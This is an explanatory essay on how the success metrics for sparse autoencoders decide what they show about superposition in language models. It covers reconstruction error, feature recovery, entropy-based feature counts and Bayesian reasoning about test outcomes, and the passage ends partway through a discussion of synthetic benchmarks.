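# How the Success Metric for Sparse Dictionaries Decides What a Test of Superposition Shows

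## Superposition and the dictionaries used to look for it

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is represented as a direction, and only a few are active at once. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. Since 2023, researchers have usually looked for these features in a language model by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, on the model's internal states. The SAE produces a sparse dictionary, which is a set of directions, usually more numerous than the dimensions, a few of which add up to approximately any given state. People often cite these dictionaries as evidence for superposition, but the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as a successful dictionary.

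### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In Pythia-70M, the smaller of the paper's two models, each residual stream vector has 512 entries. Each vector is therefore a point in a 512-dimensional space, and we can ask whether particular directions in that space have meaning.

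Word embeddings gave an early reason to think so. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one direction carried gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turn this into a general picture. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁, feature 2 with strength x₂ and so on, and each feature i has its own direction wᵢ, the activation is

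h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried a version of this on an image network. They added the network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline. The same sum on raw pixels showed no such advantage.

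Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate one neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. A neuron is a single entry of certain activation vectors. Here, a true feature means a direction that the network itself uses to represent something.

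Dictionaries are needed because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, in which there are too many features for each to have its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition by themselves, because rotating the features can also produce them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features on perpendicular directions, one per neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and there are still only two features.

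### Why a network might store more features than it has dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Any further feature needs a direction that overlaps with others, so reading off one feature also picks up some of the overlapping features, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when interference is worth tolerating.

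They generate n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes these n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to get them back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

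Without the ReLU, the loss has two competing terms. One falls as more features get their own direction, and the other grows with the square of each overlap between directions. The second term always cancels the gain from an extra feature, so the linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU and sparse inputs, interference does less harm, because most inputs have at most one active feature and the ReLU sets negative interference to zero. With five features in two dimensions, the network trained on dense data stored two features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

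Three features in two dimensions are few enough to compute by hand, and Shi and colleagues use this case. Place the directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120° apart, so that the inner product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the activation is (1, 0), and projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readout is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read out at half their strength. If all three are active with value 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

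Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is on (value 1) with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the three-way arrangement is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and guessing the average for the third has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the errors are about 0.004 and 0.048, a twelvefold difference. The three-way arrangement has the lower error whenever p is below one third.

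The nonlinear readout matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues show that when two features are stored in opposite directions on a single line, the best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The share recovered by a ReLU readout approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces hold far more of them than the plane does. The directions must still be readable when several are active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, under reasonable sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features in a form that later layers can easily read. But according to Shi and colleagues, the width that a single linear readout needs grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

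A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and can benefit from doing so, but this does not yet show that language models do. The toy data were built to be sparse and to contain more features than the model has dimensions, and the model is trained to reconstruct every feature. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Four claims that travel together

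Discussions of superposition in language models tend to conflate several claims. An experiment can support one of them without affecting the case for the others, so it helps to name each one.

Additivity is the claim that an activation is, at least approximately, a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. The embedding arithmetic and the elephant picture both bear on this claim. The days of the week and the months may be exceptions. Shi and colleagues report work by Engels and colleagues in which each set lies on a circle inside a two-dimensional subspace, which one direction with one strength cannot capture. Whether these are real exceptions is contested, since a circle can also arise from correlated one-dimensional features that share a layer.

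Sparsity is the claim that few features are active on any one input. Additivity could hold without sparsity, because an activation could be a sum of feature directions with hundreds of them active on every input. In the three-feature example, the advantage of overlapping directions disappears once the features are active more than a third of the time.

Excess, the claim that features outnumber dimensions, is the part of the hypothesis specific to superposition. A network with 300 perpendicular features in 512 dimensions, with only a handful active at a time, would satisfy additivity and sparsity but have no superposition.

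Excess is also the easiest claim to assume by accident. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) match the hypotheses to parts of the SAE. Its linear decoder presupposes additivity, and giving it more latents than dimensions presupposes excess. (A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its own direction and activation.) In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Researchers choose a dictionary's width before training, so this figure is not a count of what the layer contains. Shi and colleagues cite a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish that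 there are 30 million features.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features from the entropy of the SAE's activations. It converts the entropy into an effective number of features and diagnoses superposition when this number exceeds the dimension of the layer. This is better than using the SAE's width as the count, but the estimate still depends on the SAE, so it rises if training has split one true feature into five latents.

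The last claim, use, is that the network computes with these directions as its units. This claim is not part of the superposition hypothesis, but much of the interest in SAEs depends on it. Anthropic's summary of *Towards monosemanticity* presents the features as "better units of analysis" than neurons, which can easily be read as a claim about how the network computes rather than a convenient way to describe it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues showing that a linear map can read the logical AND of every pair of inputs from a one-layer network with suitable random weights, even though the network was never trained to compute any of them. Reading a feature successfully therefore doesn't show whether later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

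### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors. They aim to find a dictionary in which every one of those vectors has a close match. Statisticians and neuroscientists had studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, well before anyone applied it to language models.

The researcher first runs the language model over a large amount of text and saves the activations from one layer. Each saved activation h then passes through two steps:

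z = σ(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E has one row per latent. It projects the activation onto each row and adds an offset a. The activation function σ, a ReLU in the original design, sets most of the results to zero, and the rest are the activations z of the latents. The decoder D has one column per latent, and these columns are the dictionary. It multiplies each column by its latent's activation, then adds the products and a constant c to get the reconstruction ĥ. Cunningham and colleagues set the size of the dictionary as a multiple of the activation's length, so a multiple of two gives 1,024 latents for 512 dimensions.

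Training adjusts E, D, a and c to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents' activations, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a smaller sum. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more columns than dimensions could reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, most of them using many latents. The columns usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latents' activations in proportion, without making those activations any sparser.

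In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the decoder is the encoder transposed, and the encoder performs the same operation as the readout in the toy model. With the three directions at 120 degrees as the dictionary and all offsets at zero, this version reconstructs the activation (1, 0) exactly, but it reconstructs the activation for features 1 and 2 together at half its length. A dictionary made up of exactly the true features therefore still leaves a reconstruction error.

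Later designs mostly change how the SAE selects its active latents:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the design above, and its penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to be active.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so that k is an average and one input can use more latents than another.
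- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, with a penalty on the number of active latents in place of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, at several nested sizes, which favours general latents early in the list.

### Judging a dictionary without the answers

The training objective doesn't refer to true features, and an SAE can do better on it by departing from them. Suppose we return to the activation for features 1 and 2 together, add a fourth latent that points straight at it, and keep only the largest latent on each input, as TopK does with k = 1. The data contain no fourth feature, but the SAE now reconstructs this activation perfectly from one latent, where the true dictionary used two and got it wrong. In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues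 (2025) note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them.

In a three-feature example the mistake is visible because the features were there from the start, written down. Nobody has such a list for a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives this as the reason why the field depends on proxy metrics, that is, on quantities one can measure standing in for the one that matters. The main stand-ins are these:

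- Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction.
- Explained variance is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.
- Spliced-in loss is the network's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- Loss recovered rescales the spliced-in loss so that 100% is the untouched network and 0% is the network with that activation ablated, for instance set to zero.
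- The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a latent, predicts where that latent is active.
- Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can detect a concept that people have named in advance, such as sentiment.

Most of these metrics are proxies for feature recovery, which is how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Researchers can measure feature recovery only on synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides such data at a fairly large scale, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions.

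## What turns a score into a passed or failed test

The superposition hypothesis is a claim about a network, while explained variance, L0 and loss recovered describe a dictionary trained on the network's activations. Predicting a particular score from the hypothesis therefore requires further assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. Much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders is about these assumptions, not the measurements.

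### From the hypothesis to an expected score

Written out, the argument that superposition predicts a good score has four premises:

1. Hypothesis: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, as directions of which only a few are active at once.
2. Training: if such features exist, training an SAE on the activations finds them, at least approximately.
3. Measure: a dictionary that contains the features gets a good score.
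4. Threshold: a good score is one above some stated value.

It follows that the SAE will score above the threshold. For that score to favour the hypothesis, we also need to know what score a rival account predicts. The rival might be that the network has no more features than dimensions, or that the SAE picks up patterns in the text that the network never uses. If the rival predicts the same score, the result doesn't favour either account.

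The training premise has little theory behind it. Shi and colleagues point out that reading out feature values accurately doesn't by itself identify the features' directions, and that one theorem on identifying features assumes as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition. Recovering sparse features exactly from fewer dimensions is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gives this as one reason for using a simple SAE instead of a more powerful method. A network isn't solving an NP-hard problem at each layer, so a more powerful method might extract features that the network itself can't access. Training can therefore miss features that the network uses or find features that it can't use.

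Choosing the measure and the threshold is hardly easier. The Anthropic team spent some time looking for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. They first tried total information, which favors the dictionary that gives the shortest overall description of the data. By this measure, some dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per input scored better than much sparser ones, and the ranking didn't generally match the team's sense of which latents were interpretable. They eventually combined manual inspection, the frequency with which latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models. That is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it doesn't set a score at which the hypothesis would have failed.

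### What people give up when the score is bad

According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, a hypothesis implies an observable result only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one.

Someone confident of superposition will usually give up the training premise and conclude that the dictionary was too small or the penalty badly chosen. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's smaller dictionaries had many latents that each fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was strange, because the network could get the same effect without using that layer. The team's explanation was that the network has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary merges.

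Researchers can also reject the measure, as the same team did with total information, or reject the hypothesis, as a sceptic would. Logic alone permits all of these responses, so choosing between them requires other evidence about the training method and the measure.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is legitimate when the new explanation can be checked separately. The larger dictionaries did contain "P" latents for separate contexts. A stronger case is base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for it, but a dictionary eight times larger had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third followed no obvious rule. Anthropic suspected that the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text, and decoded the examples, which could have shown that explanation to be wrong. The strongest examples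 for this latent contained readable text, and none of the strongest examples for the other two did.

The team also concluded from their account of merged and split features that the correct number of latents matters less than it might seem. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a dictionary of any size gives an acceptable summary, no result can show that a given size is wrong.

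Sometimes researchers respond to a bad result by dropping an assumption that people had treated as part of the hypothesis. One such assumption was that if superposition explains polysemantic neurons, removing it should leave each neuron with one meaning. Anthropic trained networks with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team gave up the assumption and supported this with a small calculation. They did not conclude that ordinary networks lack superposition.

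Suppose each input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic, on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce polysemantic neurons without superposition, as can rotated features.

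### How far a score should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much the rival account matters. The odds on the hypothesis after seeing a score are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

probability of the score if the features are real ÷ probability of the score if they are not

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds, a belief of 50%.

| Invented case | Good score expected if features are real | Good score expected if not | Belief after a good score | Belief after a bad score |
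|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every dictionary passes | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| The measure separates the accounts | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Same measure, but training works only half the time | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| The design guarantees the score | 100% | 100% | 50% | cannot occur |

In the top row, the good score has a 90% probability under the hypothesis and an 80% probability under the rival. Observing that score raises belief in the hypothesis only from 50% to about 53%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) is 0.53. If the score had only a 10% probability under the rival, the same result would raise belief to 90%. A report of a good score therefore also needs to include the second column, which gives the score's probability under the rival.

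That column is hard to fill in for a real network, because nobody can remove a language model's superposition while keeping everything else the same. Researchers use substitutes such as random baselines, though a random baseline is not the same as a network without superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines stay competitive with fully trained SAEs on four common metrics. If a random baseline does well on a metric, a dictionary can pass that metric without having learned the features.

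### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

A bad score contradicts the four premises taken together, so at least one of them must be false. A good score is compatible with all four, but also with a false hypothesis, or with a true hypothesis and a dictionary that missed the features and scores well for some other reason.

How much a pass or failure should change belief depends on whether the doubt is about the test or the training. When nearly every dictionary passes, a pass is weak evidence and a failure is stronger evidence, as in the top row of the table. When training is unreliable, a surprising pass is still strong evidence, but a failure is much weaker evidence. The third row assumes that when training fails, a good score is as likely as it would be without any features, so the chance of a good score when features exist is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Compared with the row above,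 belief after a good score drops only from 90% to 83%, while belief after a bad score rises from 10% to 36% because failed training is now a plausible explanation.

This gives defenders of superposition a fair reply to many negative results. But anyone who says that SAEs often fail to find features that exist has to apply the same doubt to the latents of a dictionary that scored well on an easy test.

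Researchers also change the settings and train again after a bad score, but tend to stop after a good one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dictionary has a 10% chance of a good score if the features aren't real, and that a team makes ten independent attempts with different settings. The chance of at least one good score in that case is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the features are real and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, at least one success is nearly certain. A reader who was 50% confident that the features are real and sees only the best of the ten scores should become about 61% confident, not the 90% that a good score from a single attempt would justify. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the settings and the threshold in advance or by reporting every run.

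### What the designer builds in

The bottom row of the table covers any property that the SAE has by construction. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic explains that it looked for a sparse and overcomplete decomposition (one with more directions than dimensions) because it believed that the layer was probably in superposition. The team chose widths of up to 131,072 latents for 512 neurons, which settles overcompleteness in advance, and the L1 penalty does much the same for sparsity.

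Neither property can then count as a discovery about the network. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe sparsity and dictionary size as cutoffs the analyst imposes, which set the finest detail the tool can resolve. They distinguish these from any cutoffs the network acquired in training. They want the two kinds to match, but an SAE's settings don't show whether they do.

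Besides additivity, the SAE's design assumes that a linear map can read out the features, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* notes. These assumptions don't entirely guarantee a good reconstruction. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites the fact that SAEs explain much of the variance in a language model's activations as empirical support for linear representation. This is a real result, because the share of variance explained could have been low. But the argument still lacks a measure of how much variance a sparse, overcomplete dictionary would explain in activations without linearly represented features.

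The number of latents that stay in use seems more like a discovery, since a wide dictionary can leave some latents permanently inactive. In the dictionary Anthropic studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. That leaves 3,636 latents, about seven times the number of neurons.

An SAE can, however, use extra latents even when there are no extra features. In *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind (2024) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. Smith notes that a dictionary with enough latents could learn all nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six features. Each of the nine latents would be in use and easy to describe. If the network had six dimensions, counting the dictionary's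 latents would suggest superposition where there was none.

### Measuring superposition from a dictionary's entropy

The entropy measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which Leonard Bereska and colleagues published in December 2025, starts from each latent's share of the total activation over many inputs:

pᵢ = total activation of latent i ÷ total activation of all latents

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

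F = e^H

ψ = F ÷ N

H is the entropy of the shares, F is the effective number of features and N is the number of neurons. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If one latent has nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Latents that rarely fire add little to F, so a long tail of them affects it less than it affects a plain count. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but the effective number was 5,600. The authors diagnose superposition when ψ is above 1.

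A network with two perpendicular features in two dimensions, equally active on average, shows the effect of split features. A dictionary with one latent for each feature correctly gives F = 2 and ψ = 1. If the SAE instead splits each feature evenly between two latents that point the same way but fire in different contexts, each of the four latents has a quarter of the activation. Then F = 4 and ψ = 2, which indicates superposition even though the network hasn't changed.

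Bereska and colleagues give several reasons why one has to trust the dictionary before trusting the feature count. The strength of the L1 penalty and the size of the dictionary affect the count, and a different initialisation can change it for an identical network. Latents that play no part in the network's computation inflate the count, while poor reconstruction may lower it. A wider SAE may split a broad feature into specific ones, which makes it unclear whether the researcher is discovering features or creating them. The formula also assumes that features are directions that contribute independently, and this assumption systematically fails in real networks. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not reading F as a literal number of features.

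That advice is sound, but it rules out the use that matters most here, which is showing that a network has more features than dimensions. This comparison of F with N requires an absolute count.

Bereska and colleagues' validation also shows how one decides which premise to give up. They trained 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into five neurons, fitted an SAE with 40 latents to each, and compared the resulting measure with a reference value computed from the toy model's own weights. The correlation was 0.94, but it fell with extreme penalties, with dictionaries too small for the features, and with very large dictionaries that split them. They attribute these failures to the toy models or to SAE training "rather than the measure itself". They can defend this explanation in a toy model because the reference value shows when the dictionary has gone wrong, but a language model has no such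 value to check it against.

A later experiment tested networks that reverse or sort short sequences. The authors compressed these networks into fewer and fewer dimensions, expecting to see different levels of superposition, but ψ never rose above 1. Once the number of dimensions fell to the effective number of features, performance declined and then collapsed. The authors kept the measure and concluded that such tasks lack the sparsity superposition needs, because they use most of their features on every input. The performance results support this explanation, since performance was measured separately and began to fall just as the dimensions ran out. The experiment shows that the entropy measure can give a negative result, which the width of a dictionary never can.

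The evidence is less clear for adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. An earlier hypothesis held that superposition causes this vulnerability, so adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features increased by up to a factor of two on simple tasks and fell by up to 60% on harder ones, and they rejected the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Shi and colleagues compared this result with a study by Gorton and Lewis, who used the SAE's reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity as their indicator. Gorton and Lewis found lower error in more robust networks, which is consistent with reduced superposition. Both indicators depend on a fitted SAE, and adversarial training may change both how well an SAE fits and how many features there are.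 Neither study settles the question until someone separates these effects.

### Two readings of a successful dictionary

*Towards Monosemanticity* is the best-known case for reading a successful dictionary as evidence. It takes no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or features are only a convenient description. It does argue that some of its results go beyond what the training method would produce by itself, and these results are stronger evidence than the dictionary's size or sparsity.

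One group of results concerns effects on the network's output. The SAE is trained only on the activations of one layer, so its training doesn't reward latents for having sensible effects later in the network. Anthropic examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Setting the latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value changed what the network wrote in a way that matched the latent's description. If the latent had reflected only a pattern in the text, these effects would probably have been absent. Anthropic chose this latent and a few others partly because they were easy to analyse, so the numbers aren't typical of latents in general.

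This is good evidence that the network uses the direction. It is more indirect evidence for excess, the claim that features outnumber dimensions. The Arabic latent doesn't match any neuron, and the closest neuron responds to a mixture of languages, but a rotated set of perpendicular features would look the same. Establishing excess this way would require showing that more than 512 directions in that layer have separate effects and that these directions aren't combinations of a smaller set.

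The other group of results concerns repetition. Anthropic trained a second network from a different random starting point and fitted a second dictionary to it. They then matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second whose activations correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. Anthropic argues that this is expected if both networks represented a definite set of features in superposition. The result is evidence against the view that latents are accidents of a particular run. However, both networks had the same design and learned from the same text, so two dictionaries that mostly described regularities in the text might also agree. Anthropic calls this the most minimal kind of universality and cites similar features in other published work as further support.

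Smith accepts much of this evidence. He calls superposition a relatively uncomplicated hypothesis, and in a comment below his essay he describes the path from the toy models to SAEs as great science, because the theory implied that such a method should find interesting representations and it did. He considers the weak claim, that networks represent many things as directions, well supported. But he objects when people conclude from the same success that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. He argues that finding many examples of the weak claim is not much evidence for this stronger one.

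Smith then separates out monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction stands for one thing that people can understand in isolation. This assumption is part of the measure premise, and if it is false, the scores can mislead. His example is a direction that works like a counter in a program, tracking how many times a step has run. It would be a true feature, but an evaluator who looked only at the texts on which it fires might find no pattern and give it a low score. In small Pythia models, he found latents that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural within one circuit, but their strongest examples across the dataset suggested something narrower. A description based on those examples would have missed what the latents did in that circuit.

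The most far-reaching objection is that a network may have knowledge that no direction represents. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program behaves as though it knows the move is better, but nothing inside it may represent the reasons. Smith calls this "tacit representation", a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dictionary could reconstruct every activation in such a system and still leave the choice unexplained. This is a reason not to treat a complete list of latents as a complete account of the network, but it isn't evidence against superposition, since a network could store more features than dimensions and also do much of its work tacitly.

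In the discussion below the essay, a reader doubted that any experiment could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that finding a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the feature model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and mentioned the work on circular representations as a case against one-dimensional features. He added that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and called this a common move. Unlike blaming the training or the measure, this changes the hypothesis itself, so the earlier scores no longer test the same claim. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and dropped the "could be" from the title.

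Smith would also have been impressed to see SAEs converge on one set of features. If a definite set of true features exists, a sufficiently wide and well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change in the curves as the settings vary. When Smith wrote this, he knew of no evidence for it, even in toy models. Bereska and colleagues have since found something close on a small artificial task. As the dictionary grew, the effective number of features levelled off if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. This doesn't establish convergence on one set of features, because two dictionaries can have the same effective number of features but contain different directions.

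## Reconstruction error and the recovery of known features

SAE training minimises reconstruction error directly, so papers usually report it first. On synthetic data, where researchers know the features, a dictionary can reconstruct the activations fairly well and still miss most of the features.

### What the error is measured against

Written as a formula, with E for the average over many inputs, the reconstruction error is:

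MSE = E‖h − ĥ‖²

This number depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times longer, the error of an equally good reconstruction is a hundred times larger. To compare layers or networks, researchers divide the error by the variance of the activations, which is their mean squared distance from the average activation h̄:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 100% means perfect reconstruction, and 0% means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) replaces the mean square of the error in this formula with its variance, so an SAE whose reconstructions are all wrong by the same vector still scores 100%. The SAE's learned constant normally removes such an offset, so the two formulas should rarely give very different scores.

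Both formulas add up the variance over all directions, so a few directions with large variance can dominate the score. If 80% of the variance lies along one direction, a dictionary that reconstructs only that direction scores 80%.

### The prediction, and who else makes it

If each activation is a sum of a few features out of many, a dictionary that contains those features should reconstruct it from a few latents with low error. The error should also fall as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary has room for more of the features.

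Researchers still read the score this way. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the smallest model, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with an L0 of 80 or 160. Explained variance was substantial almost everywhere, which they took as evidence that the SAEs were effective overall. In one early attention layer, however, the larger dictionary explained relatively little variance at either L0. He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents mainly split features and made training harder, an explanation that gives up the assumption that training finds the features.

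Data with no features can also produce the predicted pattern. Suppose the activations are points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that no direction is special, and the SAE has evenly spaced latents, with only the best one active on each input. The SAE explains 82% of the variance with 4 latents, 95% with 8 and almost 99% with 16. L0 is as low as it can be, and the error is small and falls as the dictionary grows.

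A high reconstruction score is less automatic for a language model than in a plane, because a few directions easily cover a plane but covering a space with thousands of dimensions is very hard. The score is therefore some evidence for additivity and sparsity. It is little evidence for excess (more features than dimensions), because a network with 300 sparse, perpendicular features in 512 dimensions would also allow perfect reconstruction, with only 300 latents.

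### Recovery, and an early success

Feature recovery compares the directions themselves. For each true feature fᵢ, one computes its cosine similarity with every decoder column dⱼ and keeps the largest value:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers then either average the maximum similarity over the true features, which gives the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), or count the true features whose maximum similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.

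This measure ignores surplus latents, so a dictionary that holds every true feature has perfect recovery even if it also holds thousands of spurious directions. A wide dictionary also scores above zero by chance. Among 3,200 random directions, the one nearest to a given feature has a cosine similarity with it of about 0.35 in 100 dimensions and about 0.13 in 768 dimensions.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (2022) tried to recover known features with an SAE in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, a preliminary report from the company Conjecture. They generated activations from twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. They thought it quite possible that the SAE would reconstruct the data well using directions other than the true features. They were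 slightly surprised that an SAE with a suitable L1 penalty recovered the true features almost completely.

Penalties across nearly a tenfold range worked, as did dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features. But when the penalty was too small, the SAE could reach a low reconstruction error while recovering the features poorly. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warned against judging recovery by the error alone. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* independently reproduces the toy result and lists further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

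Sharkey and colleagues next studied a small six-layer language model. Its true features were unknown, so they couldn't compute recovery and instead looked for signs that had accompanied good recovery in the toy data. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that dictionaries that had found the true features would agree, while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. Another sign was the appearance of dead latents, which never fire, once the dictionary had more latents than it needed.

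Neither sign appeared clearly in the language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and even the largest had no dead latents. The test could have supported the idea of a definite set of features but did not. The team named several possible causes, including dictionaries that were too small, too little training and noise in the activations. They also considered that a language model might have no consistent true features, which would be a problem for the hypothesis itself.

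In a later review of the post, one of its authors called the language-model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. The author also regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features for a model with 256 dimensions, because many people seemed to read too much into it.

A commenter also objected that the toy data had only two features per dimension, a very favourable ratio that keeps interference mild. Sharkey agreed that strong interference was the right setting for real networks and probably explained much of the mismatch.

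### Thirty-two features per dimension

Anton Korznikov and colleagues used a much higher ratio in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their true features are 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features activate independently, with about 20 active per input on average. The activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by a random strength.

There are two versions of the data. In one, every feature has a 0.625% probability of being active. In the other, the probabilities range from about 6% down to about three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, to imitate the long tail of rare latents that people find in language models.

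They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on each version. All had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the settings matched the data, a match that nobody can arrange for a language model.

When the features had equal frequencies, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

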